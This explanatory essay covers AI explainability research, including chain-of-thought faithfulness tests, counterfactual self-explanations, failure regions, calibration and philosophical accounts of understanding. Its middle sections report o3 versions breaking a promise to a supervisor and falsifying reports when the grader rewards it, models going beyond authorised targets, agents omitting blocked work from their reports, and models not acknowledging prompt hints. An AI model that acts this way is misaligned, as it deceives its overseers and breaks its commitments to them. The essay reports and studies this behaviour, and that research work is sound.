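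Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint written into the prompt had changed the answer. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, with almost no relation to model size. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer earlier only 35.5%. An overseer who reads chains of thought would therefore be more likely to notice cheating than deference to a professor or to a supposed earlier answer.

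The absolute percentages are less reliable than comparisons between models that went through the same test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study. Chua and Evans got 59% for it in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), against 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Young got 74.8%, and says his hints were more explicit than Anthropic's. Results also differ when different software classifies the same transcripts. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of classifying the 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The strictest classifier checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the simplest only looked for telltale phrases.

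Which text a reader sees also matters, because many products show users the answer but not the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the answers and the chains of thought separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it.

| Where hint-related words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
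| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint, although 93% of its chains of thought did. The prompt asked the models to select an option and didn't ask for reasons, so a short answer could leave out the hint without the model trying to conceal it. The word search may also overcount mentions in the chains of thought. It counts "source" as a reference to one type of hint and "evaluation" as a reference to another, and a long chain of thought may contain such words by accident.

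### Asking a model for its own counterfactuals

A user can ask a model how the input would have to differ for it to answer differently, instead of asking for its reasons. Anyone can check the reply by running the changed input. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tried this on seven models of the time. In one task, a model had to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could run the model on all of them and find, for each one, the most similar combination that got a different answer.

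When asked for a counterfactual, the models gave one that changed their prediction 97% of the time on this task, but it was usually far from the nearest one. Asked how a house would have to differ for its price to exceed $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the biggest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made changes that were too small, and on the income task only 36% of their counterfactuals changed the prediction. Across all the tasks, they found the exact nearest counterfactual 15% of the time at best. In the loan example, the officer would first be telling the employee that an income of 200 would be enough, which is far more than needed, and then that 44.5 would be enough when it wouldn't.

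More recent work is somewhat more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the model's own classification would flip. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had seen no clear benefit from a more capable model, but they began with fairly large models and set a harder task, because the edit had to flip the result without being much bigger than necessary.

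Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a common way of improving explanations can make them worse. When they told the models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the explanations became more plausible, because the edits were smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people had marked. But the explanations also became less faithful, because the edits flipped the model's own prediction less often.

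### An objection to the tests

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* questions whether tests like these suit self-explanations. Most of them change the input and check whether the output changes. That works if a model gives the same output each time, treats similar inputs alike, and relies on separate parts of the input that researchers can remove one by one. Language models often meet none of these conditions. They can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change an answer. They may still name the sentiment of a review after researchers have deleted every word that expressed it. So a change in the output, or the lack of one, may have little to do with the explanation being tested.

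Some of the switches in the hint experiments may also have happened by chance, because Young ran each question only once without a hint and once with each type. One type of hint gives a rough estimate of how many, since it added no text and only moved the wrong option to the top of the list. Models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3%. With the stolen answer key they switched in 54%, so chance can explain very little of that. But the claim about an earlier answer produced only 650 switches. If chance produced 186 of those too, more than a quarter had nothing to do with the hint, and the models had no influence to acknowledge. The low acknowledgement rate of 35.5% for that hint may therefore be partly an artefact. Repeating each run several times, as the position paper recommends, would show how many of the switches were due to chance.

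The paper's own proposal is to judge self-explanations by whether they help people make good decisions, for instance by treating them as arguments for a doctor to weigh and not as reports of what the model did. This seems sensible for a doctor who can check the argument against the patient. It doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what caused a refusal, and *From Plausible to Actionable* itself accepts that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Someone still has to test for faithfulness, with better tests if necessary. (Whether self-explanations help people predict a model is a separate question, with experiments of its own.)

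### Whom is the model serving?

Some why-questions are about a tendency rather than a single output. Suppose an AI model keeps a promise to its supervisor. It may do so because its developers want honesty, or because it expects honesty to get a high score. The second possibility arises from *reinforcement learning*, in which a *grader*, often an automatic program, scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model acting for either reason behaves the same way.

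Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believed. They could not simply write the grader's wishes into the prompt, because models sometimes recognised this as a test and chose whatever they thought would look good. Instead they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents the grader rewarded single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones. The other copy's documents reversed this. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI had behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is a subtraction:

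gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them − rate when the leadership wants them

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers have to describe what both parties want, because when they described one party's wishes at a time in early trials, the models assumed that the others wanted the same. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Without a contrasting wish, which Lipton would call a foil, the researchers couldn't tell which party the model was serving.

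To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks it failed for the user-pleasing model, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training, though the model had moved towards users compared with the original. The method also passed a test on models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tasks. For one of these models, the average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

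They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. This time the documents set honesty against finishing the task. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
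|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

So if the late version keeps its promise, a good part of the reason is that it expects the grader to reward honesty. The early version's behaviour depended much less on this expectation. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave similar results. The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, and the extra training may have changed the copies in ways the researchers didn't intend. The experiment also can't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further changes to itself, because both would produce the same gap.

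## Answering when the system fails

Suppose another lender's model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 80 of them wrong. Its accuracy is 92%, but that figure is little help to a loan officer who has to decide whether to accept one particular decision, because the 8% error rate applies equally to every application.

Now suppose that 100 of the applicants are self-employed and that 50 of the 80 errors concern them. The model is wrong about 50% of the self-employed applicants and roughly 3% of the other 900. An officer who knows this can recheck the self-employed applicants by hand and accept most of the other decisions. If the same 80 errors were spread randomly among the applicants, the officer would have to recheck everyone to catch them.

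### Scoring what a user knows

The *failure region* is the set of inputs on which a system is wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term *error boundary* for the function that marks each input as one the system gets right or wrong. They describe the user's mental model in the same form, as a function that marks the inputs on which the user trusts the system. Two numbers borrowed from the evaluation of search engines show how well the user's picture matches the real failure region:

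precision = failures among the cases the user names ÷ all the cases the user names

recall = failures among the cases the user names ÷ all failures

An officer who says "it fails for the self-employed" is describing 100 cases, and the model fails on 50 of them, so the precision is 50%. There are 80 failures in total, so the recall is 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5%. The table compares this claim with a vaguer one and a narrower one, supposing that 40 of the self-employed have long careers and that the model is wrong about 36 of them.

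| What the officer says | Cases named | Failures among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It can fail for anyone" | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 100% |
| "It fails for the self-employed" | 100 | 50 | 50% | 62.5% |
| "It fails for self-employed people with long careers" | 40 | 36 | 90% | 45% |

Bansal and colleagues call a person's mental model of when a system fails over-generalised if it includes cases that the system gets right, which lowers precision, and over-fitted if it misses cases that the system gets wrong, which lowers recall.

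How much precision an officer needs depends on the cost of a mistake. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they didn't rely on the recommendation. At those rates, accepting all 1,000 loan decisions would earn 920 × 4 − 80 × 16 = 2,400 cents. Rechecking the decisions for self-employed applicants and accepting the rest would earn 870 × 4 − 30 × 16 = 3,000 cents. But if accepting a wrong recommendation cost only 4 cents, both policies would earn 3,360 cents, so knowing that the model fails for half of the self-employed would not increase earnings.

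### Which failure regions people can learn

The experiment was a game in which players judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, an AI system called Marvin made a recommendation, which the player could accept or replace by pressing a "compute" button. The researchers had chosen the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves. They could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. The researchers recruited 25 players online for each version of the game.

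In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those, then lost money on small blue circles and learned to override it on those too. After another slip on a red one, the player worked out that colour didn't matter and made few mistakes from then on.

Players earned more when a single pair of features described the failure region (such as red and square) than when it took two pairs (such as red and square, or small and circular). They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns.

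Players also learned more slowly when Marvin's errors were less consistent. In some versions, Marvin was wrong only inside the failure region but got 15% or 30% of the cases there right. The share of players who made the best choice still rose over time. In another version, Marvin was wrong in 85% of cases inside the region and 15% of cases outside it, and the share stayed close to 50%.

The loan model has the awkward kind of failure region, with errors on both sides of the line. The officer also has a harder job than the players, who found out the result after every round. A bad loan may take years to default, and an applicant the lender refuses never gets the chance to repay. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried and failed, so the results probably overstate people's ability to learn.

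Whether a system's failures look consistent also depends on what the user can see. If the model fails mostly for self-employed people with long careers, but the officer's screen doesn't show how long they have worked, the errors among the self-employed will seem random. An officer who knew of a defect like the first lender's missing work histories would know to ask how long an applicant had worked.

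Users can be told about a system's failures instead of having to discover them all through mistakes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users *behavior descriptions*, which are statements of how a system performs on particular groups of cases. An example is "This model gets about half of self-employed applicants wrong." That description answers the officer's question directly, but it is available only if someone has checked the self-employed as a group. Research on the shape of failure regions has also accumulated slowly. As late as July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* noted that little earlier work had compared different patterns of AI errors.

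### When an update moves the errors

Suppose the officer has learned to recheck every self-employed applicant and catches all the model's mistakes about them. The lender then installs a more accurate model.

| Per 1,000 applications | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the self-employed | 50 | 10 |
| Errors among everyone else | 30 | 50 |
| Accuracy of the model | 92% | 94% |
| Errors left after the officer's recheck | 30 | 50 |

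The model has improved, but the lender now makes more mistakes because the update fixed 40 errors that the officer was already catching and added 20 that the officer has no reason to look for. In related research, Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that updating to a more accurate model can make a person and an AI perform worse as a team if the new model errs in cases where the person has learned to trust the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats this as a compatibility problem, like new software that can't open old files, except that the update has to fit the expectations that users have formed over many interactions.

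Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the old version got 920 cases right and the new one gets 20 of those wrong, the score is 900 ÷ 920, or about 98%. The other 2% are the new errors, which are the ones that hurt the lender. A developer can train a model to avoid new errors, but the model then loses some accuracy. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) eased this trade-off by tailoring updates to individual users. The gain averaged about 20% and reached 300% for certain users.

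Users of language models now face this problem every few months. The Next Web (2026) reported the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Some failures disappear from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Someone who had learned to watch for this failure would now be guarding against something that no longer shows up in that test, and the result doesn't indicate which failures to watch for instead.

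So a user who knows where last spring's model failed can't assume that the current one fails in the same places. An organisation can keep a set of its own cases and run them on each new version, but it should include cases that the old version handled well. A set of only past failures would have shown the lender the 40 improvements but none of the 20 new errors.

### Confidence scores and knowledge limits

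Some systems attach a *confidence score* to each output, a number meant to be the probability that the output is right. The scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the outputs are right. For example, about 70% of the outputs with a score of 70% should be right. Suppose the old loan model gives 800 applications a score of 98% and gets 784 of them right, and gives the other 200 a score of 68% and gets 136 right. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and they are also useful because the 200 low-scoring cases contain 64 of the 80 errors. An officer who rechecks only those cases has a precision of 32% and a recall of 80% without knowing why the model fails.

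Now suppose that the model gives the same two groups scores of 99% and 90%. It still ranks the riskier group lower, but it is overconfident, especially about that group. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use a standard measure of this, the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

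The groups are bands of similar confidence scores. Here the error is 0.8 × |0.99 − 0.98| + 0.2 × |0.90 − 0.68| = 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points.

A low calibration error is not enough to make the scores useful. A model that is right 92% of the time and gives every application a score of 92% has a calibration error of zero, but the score only repeats the model's overall accuracy. It is far too high for self-employed applicants, for whom the model is right half the time, and a little too low for everyone else. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, using the *AUC* (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

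*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a principle called *knowledge limits*. Under this principle, a system should identify cases it was not designed for, and cases in which its answers are unreliable, so that it doesn't give a judgement when it shouldn't. The report's example is a program that identifies birds. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the program should reply that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the program should say so and not name a species.

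Apples and blurry photographs are fairly easy cases, because something is visibly wrong with the input. The principle is harder to satisfy when the input looks normal. For example, a model that receives one of the first lender's false zeros may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

People don't reliably meet the standard either. Phillips and colleagues cite research showing that people, including experts, are generally poor at estimating how accurate they are. They do better when rating their confidence in a single decision, and those ratings predict accuracy better than chance.

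### Where people expect language models to fail

A language model does thousands of jobs, whereas a loan model does only one, so nobody can learn case by case where a language model fails. Users have to generalise from the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how they do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses across 79 kinds of task.

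For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people saw no connection and didn't revise their estimate. When they did revise it, they could be badly wrong. For example, people who saw a model correctly solve a problem about consumption and saving became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, solved the consumption problem but got the arithmetic wrong.

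Vafa and colleagues point out that such mistakes can make a more capable model worse in practice. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another does arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. The second can do more, but a user who sees it handle advanced calculus will naturally give it elementary calculus problems too, and get wrong answers.

To find out whether this was happening with real models, they scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched the results:

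score for one question = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the person's belief that it would answer correctly, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. The researchers averaged these scores and rescaled them from 0 to 1. With α = 1, which suits someone who will use a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits someone who wants to be 99% sure the model is right, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

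Vafa and colleagues conclude that the largest models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly. The evidence for their ranking of the models is thin. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted that the model could answer the questions it went on to get wrong, and the best and worst scores differ by about one percentage point on a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The researchers also estimated people's beliefs with a small language model trained on the survey, instead of measuring them directly for each pair. The low scores of all eight models are more notable than the differences between them. For every model, people would on average have put the chance of success at roughly 60% on questions that it failed.

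People cannot always rely on a language model, even for easy questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. They rated each question by how hard people expected it to be. The ratings were a reasonable guide, since the models made more errors on harder questions. But the models also failed on some very easy ones, and newer models had improved mainly on the hard questions. GPT-4 was an exception on the easier science questions, which it answered almost perfectly.

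Zhou and colleagues also asked people to check the models' answers, and people often accepted wrong ones. The researchers found a safe region, where people made few of these mistakes, only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams. An anagram is easy to check because you can count the letters. Checking an answer to most of the other tasks takes some of the knowledge that the user hoped to get from the model.

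All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and none used outside tools or the lengthy reasoning of later systems. Zhou and colleagues collected similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these were individual examples and don't show how common the failures were. The error rates are now out of date, but it is still hard to check an answer you couldn't have produced yourself.

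Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, and compared those estimates with the probabilities the model had calculated. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants saw each answer with the model's explanation but not its confidence score.

| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
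|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal numbers contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the reader. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers had the models begin with phrases such as "I am not sure", people's confidence fell accordingly. The researchers then selected the responses in which this wording happened to match the model's own confidence. With these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

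However, matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can look it up or ask an expert, but participants had to rely on what they already knew.

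Researchers are now extending this work. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) is about errors on easy and hard tasks, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) is about how people revise their beliefs about a system when they can give it several kinds of task.

### Whether systems report their own failures

The simplest way to learn when a system fails would be for its output to indicate the failure. Zhou and colleagues found that this had become less common in language models. Early models often produced something that wasn't an answer, whereas later ones gave plausible wrong answers, and GPT-4 hardly ever declined. Models generally didn't decline more often as the questions got harder. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, because it has usually penalised answers that hedge or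 look uncertain.

An agent can also fail partway through a task. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise twelve monthly sales reports, and the file for March is missing. The agent may summarise the other eleven with or without mentioning the gap. If it doesn't mention the gap, a user who hasn't opened the folder may think the summary is complete.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports omissions of this kind in two of OpenAI's own tests, where the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It adds that extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The earlier test of whether models exceed their authorised targets might not have revealed the problem, since a model can stay within its targets and still omit what it failed to do from its report.

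An evaluator can score an agent's reports in the same way as a user's knowledge. If an agent meets ten obstacles and reports six of them, its recall is 60%, however accurate the six reports are. But nobody can calculate recall from the reports alone. In a test, an evaluator can remove a file and see whether the agent reports that it is missing. In ordinary use, the user has to compare the agent's reports with a separate log of what it tried to do.

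## What counts as understanding a system

A loan officer who has learned to recheck self-employed applicants knows something useful about a loan model but may not understand the model. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science avoided saying what understanding is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Carl Hempel, an influential theorist of explanation, distrusted the idea because people in his day took understanding to be a feeling, and even conspiracy theories can produce that feeling. Interest revived after Henk de Regt argued in the 2000s that either the feeling or the understanding can occur without the other. Many philosophers now judge understanding by what a person can do.

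### What a person who understands can do

The best-known list of abilities comes from Alison Hills's 2016 account of *understanding why*. Hills was interested in people who know a reason only at second hand. Someone may believe, because a friend said so, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim idea of how these two claims are related. Such a person lacks what Hills calls cognitive control over the connection between a fact and the reason for it. People with that control can do six things, given suitable circumstances. For the employee whom the invented lender refused, with a score of 19 against a cut-off of 20, they can:

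- follow someone else's explanation of the refusal
- explain the refusal in their own words
- conclude from the employee's figures that the lender will refuse
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as an applicant with an income of 50, two missed payments and no time in the job, who scores 17
- start from the refusal and pick out the right reason for it
- do the same for a similar refusal

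Anyone with a good memory could do much of this after hearing one explanation. Handling the similar cases is harder to fake, because the person hasn't been told the answers.

In *Understanding*, Grimm (2009) explains that new cases matter so much because grasping how something works means being able to anticipate how a change in one part would affect the others, or fail to. In his example, a woman's knee knocks a café table and her coffee spills. Someone who hears about it later knows why the coffee spilled, but may be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, or whether it would have spilled without one. In later work, Grimm compared this grasp to having a "mobile" map in the mind, on which a person can change one value and see what follows.

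De Regt adds the abilities to model, predict and control a thing. In 2005 he and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences without exact calculations. In his view, as Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* summarises it, understanding depends on the context and the person's skills. A formula may therefore be intelligible to a loan officer but not to an applicant.

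Kareem Khalifa agrees that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists use them whenever they test rival explanations and reject the bad ones. He thinks that understanding something is knowing a correct explanation of it. Bradford Skow disagrees, since someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why it turned red. Grimm replies that requiring knowledge of the underlying mechanism would rule out most everyday understanding. People understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, even if they know no chemistry.

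Some philosophers answer that the onion chopper understands a little. The same seems true of the employee, who may know only that a missed payment counted against the application. Whether or not Khalifa's larger claim is right, the lender badly needs people who can compare explanations. Suppose one colleague says that the self-employed applicant earned too little, and another says that the software recorded the wrong number of years. An officer who can think of a check to distinguish between these explanations is close to finding the defect.

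### Six clusters of abilities

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) collected abilities like these from philosophy, psychology, education and other fields and sorted them into six clusters. Their running example is an AI system that ranks job applicants, one of whom is called April. A hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview.

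*Recognizing* means knowing what a piece of information stands for. The manager has to see that the output ranks April in tenth place. This is enough to follow the system's recommendations without knowing anything else about it. Recognizing isn't always easy, since many lay people can't read the charts and heat maps that explanation tools produce.

*Assessing* means judging accurately when something about the system is inadequate or too risky. Background knowledge is sometimes enough, as when an image classifier gives a person an absurd label. But if April suspects discrimination, she needs to know what led to her rejection to judge whether it was fair.

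*Predicting* means anticipating what the system will do. A careers consultant who has seen the system process many applications may correctly expect it to rank April highly, and so encourage her to apply. The consultant doesn't need to know how the system works. Speith and colleagues separate predicting from assessing because people can recognize a bad output that they couldn't have predicted.

*Intervening* means acting on the system to reach a goal. April can add information to her application that she knows is influential, and a developer can change how the system processes applications. Both have to reason backwards from the result they want to the change that would produce it.

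*Explaining* means giving the causes of an output or describing how the parts of the system work together. If the hiring system is a decision tree, a partial explanation might mention April's education. A complete one would describe every branching point and how they combine. Speith and colleagues put explaining on the same level as intervening. A person may intervene successfully but be unable to put the knowledge into words, or explain a system but lack the technical skill to change it.

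*Designing*, the highest level, means being able to specify which components a system needs and how they work together to meet its requirements. Speith and colleagues say that training a neural network is not enough, because the developer hasn't specified how the trained network functions. By this standard, the companies that make large language models do not understand their own products at the highest level.

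The six clusters form a pyramid, but Speith and colleagues think an explanation should provide whatever ability the person needs, which isn't always the one at the top. April needs to assess a single decision to find out whether the system treated her unfairly. An auditor called Sam, who has to check the whole system, needs to assess its statistics and predict whether it will keep meeting the chosen standard of fairness. If it doesn't, a developer needs to intervene. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) similarly defines an explanation as always being for a particular group, in a particular context and with a particular goal.

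Speith and colleagues also admit that someone may have a higher ability without a lower one. For example, a person who can explain an output may know too little about the subject to assess whether it was appropriate. The officer at the invented lender can explain both scores of 19 but can't tell that one of them is wrong. The self-employed applicant can tell that it is wrong but perhaps can't explain both scores. These two people understand different things about the system, so it would be odd to insist that one understands it better. A single grade for understanding would hide this difference.

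### Knowing that and knowing how

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, instead distinguish *comprehension*, or knowing that something is so, from *enabledness*, or knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. One of their examples is a short program that prints a song about 99 bottles, repeating a verse and reducing the count by one each time until it reaches zero.

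| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Knowing that the program prints the song and repeats the verse while the count is above zero | Seeing how each verse changes the count that controls the repetition, and noticing that the program will print "1 bottles" |
| Enabledness | Changing the program to start at 77 | Rewriting it so that it no longer prints "1 bottles" |

Speith and colleagues would count everything in this table as an ability, including the noticing. The division is still useful, because explanations often give comprehension to people who wanted enabledness. In DARPA's last row, for example, the user asks "How do I correct an error?" and gets "I know why you erred". Buschmeier and colleagues expect comprehension and enabledness to depend on each other, particularly when the task is complex. But simple skills can require little comprehension. Native English speakers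 can use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly without being able to state the rule.

### Does understanding require true explanations?

A person can have a confident, coherent account of something and be wrong. Grimm imagines a shaman in the café who believes that he spilled the coffee by willing it to spill. People have always humoured him about his powers, so his explanation fits his other beliefs, and he can even say what would have happened if he hadn't willed it. Grimm calls this subjective understanding. Objective understanding also requires a more or less correct picture of the world. A loan officer who thinks that the self-employed applicant lacked steady work has only subjective understanding, but could sincerely say "I understand why".

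Philosophers disagree about how loosely to read "more or less". This matters for AI because many explanations of neural networks, such as LIME's, come from a second, simpler model that imitates the network. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) describes what he calls the rationalization objection to these explanations. Critics say the simpler model can only rationalise the network's decisions, not explain them, because it uses a different procedure and sometimes gives a different answer.

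Fleisher replies that scientists use false models all the time. An *idealization* is a feature of a model that misrepresents the thing being modeled, such as a frictionless surface. Most philosophers who write about understanding agree that people can learn a great deal from idealized models. If tools like LIME work the same way, they can give people real understanding of a network without copying its procedure or matching all its outputs.

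Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reaches a similar view with a different argument. He would drop the requirement that explanations be true, because he thinks it is impossible to give a true causal explanation of an opaque model's decision, and the requirement would therefore mean that nobody can understand such decisions. An underground map distorts distances and the paths of the tunnels, which makes the network easier to understand, though the map must still show the right lines, stations and connections. An engineer can surely use Newton's physics to find out why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false.

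Páez's "impossible" now looks too strong. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) draws on a wide range of research that has identified mechanisms inside language models. But those findings are hard even for specialists to understand, and most people who deal with an AI system will still need simpler explanations.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, make the best case against giving falsehoods any credit. They accept that scientists use idealizations and that approximate truth is good enough. Their claim is that the false parts are merely convenient, and that any understanding comes from the true parts. Their main example is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to its number of particles N (k is a constant). The usual derivation assumes, falsely, that the particles do not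 interact. A more accurate derivation includes the interactions:

PV ÷ NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for those among three, and so on. In a hot, thin gas the volume is large, so every term after the 1 almost vanishes and the ideal gas law remains. Physicists can therefore learn from the accurate version, with more work, that the interactions barely matter. The false assumption was safe only because it agreed with the accurate version on this point. Otherwise it would have led physicists to ignore something important.

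A defender of idealizations might answer that without the false assumption, people would never have noticed that the interactions don't matter. Sullivan and Khalifa reply that the same defence would work for absurd beliefs. They imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by believing that gas particles are sentient beings who have banished Einstein from their community. This belief leads them to a truth, but it has no value as knowledge.

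Their argument concerns physics, but it raises a difficulty for explanations of AI. Physicists can put the interactions back in and confirm that they vanish. People who have a simple model of a neural network usually have no accurate account to compare it with. They can check whether the simple model gives the same outputs as the network, but matching outputs don't show that both produce them for the same reasons.

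Suppose an officer at the lender simplifies the formula by leaving out years in the job. The employee then scores 18 instead of 19, which doesn't change the decision. But another employee, with an income of 36, no missed payments and ten years in the job, also scores 18 under the simplified formula, while the real score is 28 and the lender approves. For the self-employed, the simplified formula always gives the system's exact score, because the software records zero years for all of them. To find out for which applicants the simplified formula is misleading, the officer has to compare its results with the system's.

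The two sides are closer on this practical point than they seem. Páez wants simplified models to be as faithful as possible, with their limits fully disclosed, and he agrees with earlier researchers that users must know where such a model breaks down. Sullivan and Khalifa could accept all of that. They disagree with him about whether a model's false parts deserve any credit for the understanding it gives, but an overseer doesn't have to settle that. Whether existing tools are good enough is a harder question. *SIDEs* (2024) proposes a framework for telling successful idealizations in AI explanations from deceptive ones, finds that the leading methods for ranking features and producing counterfactuals fall short, and suggests remedies. So Fleisher may be right that simplified models can give understanding in principle, even if many of those in use do not.

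### A clerk with a perfect memory

Two difficult cases test the idea that understanding consists in abilities. In the first, a clerk has memorised what the lender's system does with every possible application but has never seen the formula. There are 181,302 possible applications if incomes run from 0 to 200 in whole thousands, missed payments from 0 to 10 and years in the job from 0 to 40, and every applicant is either employed or self-employed.

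This clerk predicts the system perfectly, and so better than the officer does. The officer expects the self-employed applicant with ten years of work to be approved, but the clerk remembers that the system refuses. The clerk can also answer any "what if?" question about an application, and can search the memorised cases and tell the employee that an income of 46 would have been enough. If understanding consists of abilities, the clerk seems to understand the system well.

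Speith and colleagues discuss related cases, in which someone parrots an explanation or guesses a system's outputs correctly by luck. They doubt that these people are really explaining or predicting, and suggest asking them to reformulate the explanation or predict a range of counterfactual cases. These tests would expose a clerk who had memorised only part of the list, but a clerk who had memorised all of it would still pass the prediction test.

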